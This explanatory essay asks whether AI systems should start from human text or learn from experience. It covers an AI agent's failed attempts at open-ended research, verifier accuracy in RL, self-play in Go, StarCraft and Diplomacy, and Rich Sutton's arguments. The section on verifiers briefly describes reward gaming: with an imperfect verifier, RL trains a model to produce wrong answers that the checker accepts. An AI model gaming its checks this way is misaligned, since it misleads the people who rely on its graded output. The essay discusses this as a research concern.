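Agents have done much worse on research questions that no program can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to graphics processors for experiments. It could not look up the original findings. The original authors, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper.

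Both authors rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how this part would go expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but it failed instead at deciding what to try and when an answer was good enough.

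One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, compared this to a proof by example. In the other project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring methods, but chose one after five hours. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

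The agent had a critic, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over about fifteen rounds, the critic never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it needed to start again with a better design.

This is a small study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have since come out. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. They have not yet published results for Astra or Claude Opus 5.

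### The cost of checking

Mathematics differs from open-ended research partly in how long it takes to grade an attempt. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, and a program graded each one almost instantly. If each had been a research paper that took an expert ten hours to judge, grading them all would have taken 53 million hours, or more than 26,000 working years. The mathematician Terence Tao made the same point about long proofs in June 2025, saying "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

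The verifier also has to be very accurate, especially on hard problems. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones:

| Model's success rate | Share of rewarded answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

RL makes every rewarded answer more likely, including the wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers is adequate when the model is right half the time. When the model is right once in a thousand attempts, about ten out of eleven rewards go to mistakes, and training mostly teaches the model to produce errors that the verifier accepts. Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof, so they remain useful even when the model very rarely succeeds.

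The Riemann hypothesis also shows how a formal proof moves work from checking to writing. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof without AI and shared the 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it after the Lean community had certified all 17 million lines of Alpöge's code. Writing a proof in such detail would take a person far too long, but a model can do it, and checking the result then takes little effort.

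RL can help even without formal checking. In July 2025, a month after Tao's remark, an OpenAI model wrote proofs in ordinary language that reached gold-medal standard on that year's olympiad. Three former medallists graded the proofs, but only for the final test. The company credited general-purpose RL but didn't explain how it had rewarded proofs during training.

For open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through RL. Their agent's critic rejected two bad papers, but it was never tested on a good one, so it might reject everything. One of the outside AI reviewers the agent consulted wrongly recommended accepting early drafts. To check a reviewer's reliability, researchers would have to test it on many good and bad papers that experts had already judged, and each of those judgments can take days.

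## Whether starting from human text holds a system back

The mathematics results of 2026 came from systems that started from human writing and went beyond it. A system that had never learned from people might go further. Games give the clearest evidence, because researchers can train one agent on records of human play and another without them, then have the two compete.

### Go with and without human games

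The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play. In 2017 DeepMind left out the first step. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Its network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search program used the network to run 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then brought the network closer to the search's choices, which improved the next search.

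After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, 100 games to none. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh said the result suggested that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the new design by training old and new networks on the same games. Two changes added about 600 rating points each, or 1,200 in all. A player who is *d* points ahead can expect to win this share of games:

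1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For *d* = 1,200 the share is 99.9 per cent, and a player with that share would win 100 games in a row about nine times in ten. The new network could therefore have won 100–0 even if the human games had made no difference.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method but started from human games. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, but lost 89–11 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The human games still weren't the only difference, since Master also used board features that people had designed and quick simulated games to judge positions. If the human games did hold Master back, it still played better than any human had.

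In another test, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The result shows the weakness of imitation alone, but the test didn't include the combination of imitation and RL that developers of language models use.

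AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a way of capturing stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training, so the order in which people learn Go evidently isn't the only one that works.

### StarCraft and the need to explore

DeepMind got a very different result in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called AlphaStar. To find out how much human games contributed, they ran a simplified version with one map, one type of army and a limited amount of training:

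| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" opponent has a rating of 418. The agent trained without human data would score about 18 per cent of the points against it on average, according to the formula above.

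Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so RL will train it to go back to ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to carry out a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation almost never produces. An agent can learn from human games that the strategy exists and roughly how it works.

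Starting from imitation provided only part of the benefit. Adding RL to imitation gained just 84 points, while adding the penalty and the strategy rewards gained another 520. The penalty and the rewards both used human play throughout training, which kept the agent from abandoning strategies before it had learned to use them well. OpenAI's Minecraft agents needed a similar penalty.

Human data didn't limit the full AlphaStar system to the level of the people it imitated. It ranked above 84 per cent of human players after imitation alone, and above 99.8 per cent after 44 days of RL. The simplified runs stopped after ten billion steps, so they don't show whether an agent without human data would eventually have caught up. In Go, too, the system that imitated human play was ahead at first.

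### Diplomacy and human conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and need temporary allies to make progress. Researchers often use a version without talking, in which players can signal only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, far too many to try at random, so DORA made small changes to actions that already looked good, such as giving new orders to a few neighbouring units.

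The method worked extremely well in a two-player version of the game. Over 26 games DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players, after a correction for luck. The seven-player game went differently. When one agent plays six copies of another, equally good agents would score one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, in the results below, is an earlier agent built on human games:

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one |
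|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used RL | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly as a lone player among copies of the other. Even two DORA agents, trained the same way from different random numbers, did badly among each other's copies. Bakhtin and colleagues think each run settled on its own conventions. When two allied units attack, for example, one has to move while the other supports exactly that move. Either unit can take either role, but an ally that expects the opposite arrangement gives useless support. If a game had ten such choices, each with two equally good options, two groups choosing independently would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 cases.

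Two-player games avoid this problem when one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games there is a strategy π* for which

u(π*, σ) ≥ v for every opposing strategy σ

Here *u* is the player's average result, and *v* is a fixed value that equals a draw if the game is balanced. A player who has found π* won't lose on average, whatever the opponent's habits. No such guarantee exists with seven players and shifting alliances, even with unlimited computation.

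In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built Diplodocus, an agent designed to fit in with human players while playing better than they do. During training, each simulated player is penalized for departing from the moves of a network trained to imitate human play, similar to the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point during RL. Diplodocus chooses its own moves under a small penalty but allows for the possibility that other players have a large one, so it looks for strong moves while expecting others to play like humans.

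In a tournament with 62 human players, each game had one agent and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 per cent, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd with 13 per cent, close to the 14 per cent that an average player would score. The researchers caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Its lead over DORA is more certain, at nearly three times the standard error.

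Starting from human games wasn't enough here either. In matches among a mixture of agents, one that began with human data and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for DORA and 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus. Without the penalty, the agent had gradually moved away from human play during self-play.

### Where human data can be left out

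In Go and two-player Diplomacy, the rules decide who has won, a computer can simulate play exactly, a good strategy works against anyone, and an agent can find better strategies by making small changes to its current behaviour. StarCraft meets all but the last of these conditions. More computation might overcome this, or people might help in another way, such as by designing rewards. OpenAI used rewards carefully designed by experts for Dota 2, another complicated video game, much as Dreamer was rewarded for reaching milestones on the way to a diamond in Minecraft.

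When success depends on human conventions, computation can't replace information about people. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that had to invent a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

An agent could still learn conventions by interacting with people instead of reading what they have written. That would be very slow, because a person would have to take part in every attempt, and a model that starts with random weights would need millions of attempts before it wrote anything a person could understand.

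### The bitter lesson

Sutton expects human data to lose its importance even outside games. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, later overtook those programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

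The history applies less clearly to language models than to games. In speech and vision, successful systems used learning instead of rules that experts wrote by hand, but they learned from speech that people had transcribed and pictures that people had labelled. These examples are therefore evidence against hand-written knowledge and for learning from large amounts of human data. Only the game examples include a system that did better after its developers removed the human data as well.

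In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from August 2026, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They make use of an enormous amount of computation, but they also depend on a finite internet, and he thinks this reliance on human knowledge will eventually hold them back.

He also said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends". AlphaGo Zero's success made him feel vindicated, but he thought the result could have gone the other way because prior knowledge can help. When Patel asked him in 2025 why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, he replied that this wasn't bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach. He admitted that this explanation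 was speculative.

This is a prediction about research habits, and it could be right even if human text is a good starting point. Laboratories might keep collecting documents and paying experts for answers when they should be working on better ways to learn from experience. The rapid growth of RL since 2024 suggests that developers aren't completely committed to human text, though nearly all of them still apply RL to a pretrained model.

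### Text without a goal

Sutton also objects to treating what a model learns from text as a prior. He told Patel that a prior has to be a first guess about something that can turn out to be true or false. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test its guess. But when a language model replies in conversation, nothing defines what the right reply would have been. He doesn't accept next-token prediction as a goal either, because predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next.

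Patel answered that a model can describe how a user is likely to respond. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in the sense he means, because the model won't change if the user does something else. Patel pointed out that models do change course within a single piece of reasoning, for instance when they abandon a wrong approach to a mathematics problem. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because a system can calculate the consequences of assumptions, but has to learn what happens in the world from experience.

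Pretraining does have a standard of truth, the token that the writer used, but Sutton is right that this standard concerns what people write and not what follows from the model's actions. RL removes much of this difficulty. Once a reward defines success, the probabilities that a model learned from text become guesses about which actions will succeed, and RL tests them against the reward. The guesses of R1-Zero's base model were right often enough for RL to improve on them, so they were useful by Sutton's own standard. His objection applies more strongly to a model that nobody trains after pretraining, or to work for which nobody can define a reward.

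### The era of experience

In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, his former student and the leader of the AlphaGo project, set out an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that agents will learn mainly from data they generate by acting. Such an agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It would act through computers, instruments and robots, and might develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

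Developers often train language models on people's opinions of their answers. For example, an expert might read a cake recipe and decide whether it looks good. The essay's most important proposal is to use what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which depend on what actually happened. Someone would bake the cake and report how it tasted. An expert who dislikes an unusual recipe on paper will give it a low score, so the agent can't discover that it works. Silver and Sutton call this limit on performance "impenetrable".

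The argument about human judges is strong, but it doesn't show that human text imposes the same limit. A model could read every cookbook and then learn from the taste of its cakes. AlphaProof, the essay's main example, works this way. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more through RL. Silver and Sutton also say that agents will build on today's foundations, and that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of independent learning. The essay is milder on this point than Sutton's interviews.

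They also explain why developers turned to human data. Earlier RL agents mastered simulations with a single, precise reward, but never moved on to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models could handle a wider range of tasks, but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The essay's hope is to combine both strengths.

Human text could also pass on mistaken ways of thinking. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago and explains physical events as the work of spirits. To correct this mistake, the agent would need to make predictions, run experiments and revise its beliefs when the predictions failed, because more reasoning of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

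That would work only if the agent tried the right experiments. Suppose that a baking agent has learned from books that kneaded dough gives a good loaf 70 per cent of the time and unkneaded dough 20 per cent. In fact, unkneaded dough that rises overnight works 80 per cent of the time. An agent that always chooses the method with the higher estimate will knead every loaf and never discover this. If it tries the other method for 5 per cent of its loaves, it will make about 50 unkneaded loaves in every 1,000. About 40 of those will be good, and it will correct its estimate. Human text can therefore hold back a learner that explores too little, although a learner without any text would also have to discover basic facts, such as that bread needs flour.

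Experiments in the physical world take time. According to the essay, even a drug designed with AI's help needs trials that can't be finished quickly. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played millions of games in three days because Go can be played entirely on a computer.

### A world too big for any agent

Sutton and Khurram Javed base their case for constant learning on their big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. No agent can represent all of it accurately, so each needs an approximation that suits the part it is dealing with, and has to adjust when it moves to another part.

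For a simple case, take a baker who can remember only one rising time. Dough needs 60 minutes in summer and 120 in winter. A fixed time of 90 minutes is wrong by 30 minutes for every loaf. Now suppose that the baker adjusts the time after each loaf and halves the error. When the season changes, the errors are

60 + 30 + 15 + 7.5 + … ≈ 120 minutes in total

Over a season of 90 loaves, that averages 1.3 minutes per loaf. A baker who could remember both times wouldn't have to adjust. The hypothesis is that the real world always has more such differences than an agent can remember.

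This is a good argument against relying on fixed weights, though a model can also adjust to its surroundings through its context, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. It has much less bearing on where learning should begin. A baker who starts with 90 minutes from a book and adjusts will eventually do about as well as one who starts with a random number, and will probably waste fewer loaves early on.

### Replies to Sutton

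Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing either, as the newborn zebra shows, so an artificial learner needs some replacement for what evolution gave them. Sutton could answer that evolution's results were tested by whether animals survived, while most of what is on the internet was never tested. Pretraining may well supply worse guesses than evolution did for that reason, but they can still be much better than random ones.

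After his interview with Sutton, Patel defended human text by citing OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of it to fossil fuel. Patel argued that a limited supply doesn't make its use a dead end, because people couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without a cheap and plentiful fuel in between. He added that the versions of AlphaGo trained with and without human games were both superhuman, so human data may matter less as training grows. The comparison also favours Sutton in one way, since economies built around coal and oil have been hard to change, and he fears a similar attachment among AI researchers.

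If human priors are a temporary aid, later systems may not need to read the internet. Sutton expects something similar for robots. He said in the Sequoia Capital interview that nobody will train each new robot from scratch, because people can copy an experienced one and let it keep learning. But if the first robot in such a line began as a language model, all its successors would inherit something from human text, even if experience had replaced most of it.

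The StarCraft and Diplomacy agents complicate this view because they did best when they kept using human data throughout training. Diplodocus needed human data for as long as it played with people. AlphaStar may have needed it only because it explored poorly, so with a better exploration method it might need human data only temporarily.

### Oak Lab, Ineffable Intelligence and a decisive test

Sutton and Javed are trying to show that experience can do more. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which also relies on RL. Neither company has yet presented a general system that learned mainly from its own experience.

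The best evidence for Oak Lab's approach is older and much narrower. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random values, and networks trained with it kept learning. Sutton also thinks these ideas can cure catastrophic forgetting, but this experiment did not test how well a network remembered old tasks.

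To settle the dispute, researchers would need to repeat the Go comparison in a broader field. They could train two copies of the same network with the same RL method and the same amount of computation, starting one from human text and the other from random weights. Programming would suit this because a computer can run the code and check the result. Both copies would need the same rewards, and those rewards couldn't include milestones that give one copy human knowledge by another route.

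The training would also have to be long, because in Go, a researcher who stopped after the first few hours would have concluded that human data was better. If the system without text started far behind and then overtook the text-trained system, that would be strong evidence for Sutton, especially if the text-trained system had stopped improving. If the system without text never wrote a working program, or if the gap stayed the same after a hundred times as much computation, his case would be much weaker. A text-trained system that kept improving for years through its own experience, and found methods that human experts had rejected, would also count against the claim that human text is the wrong place to start.
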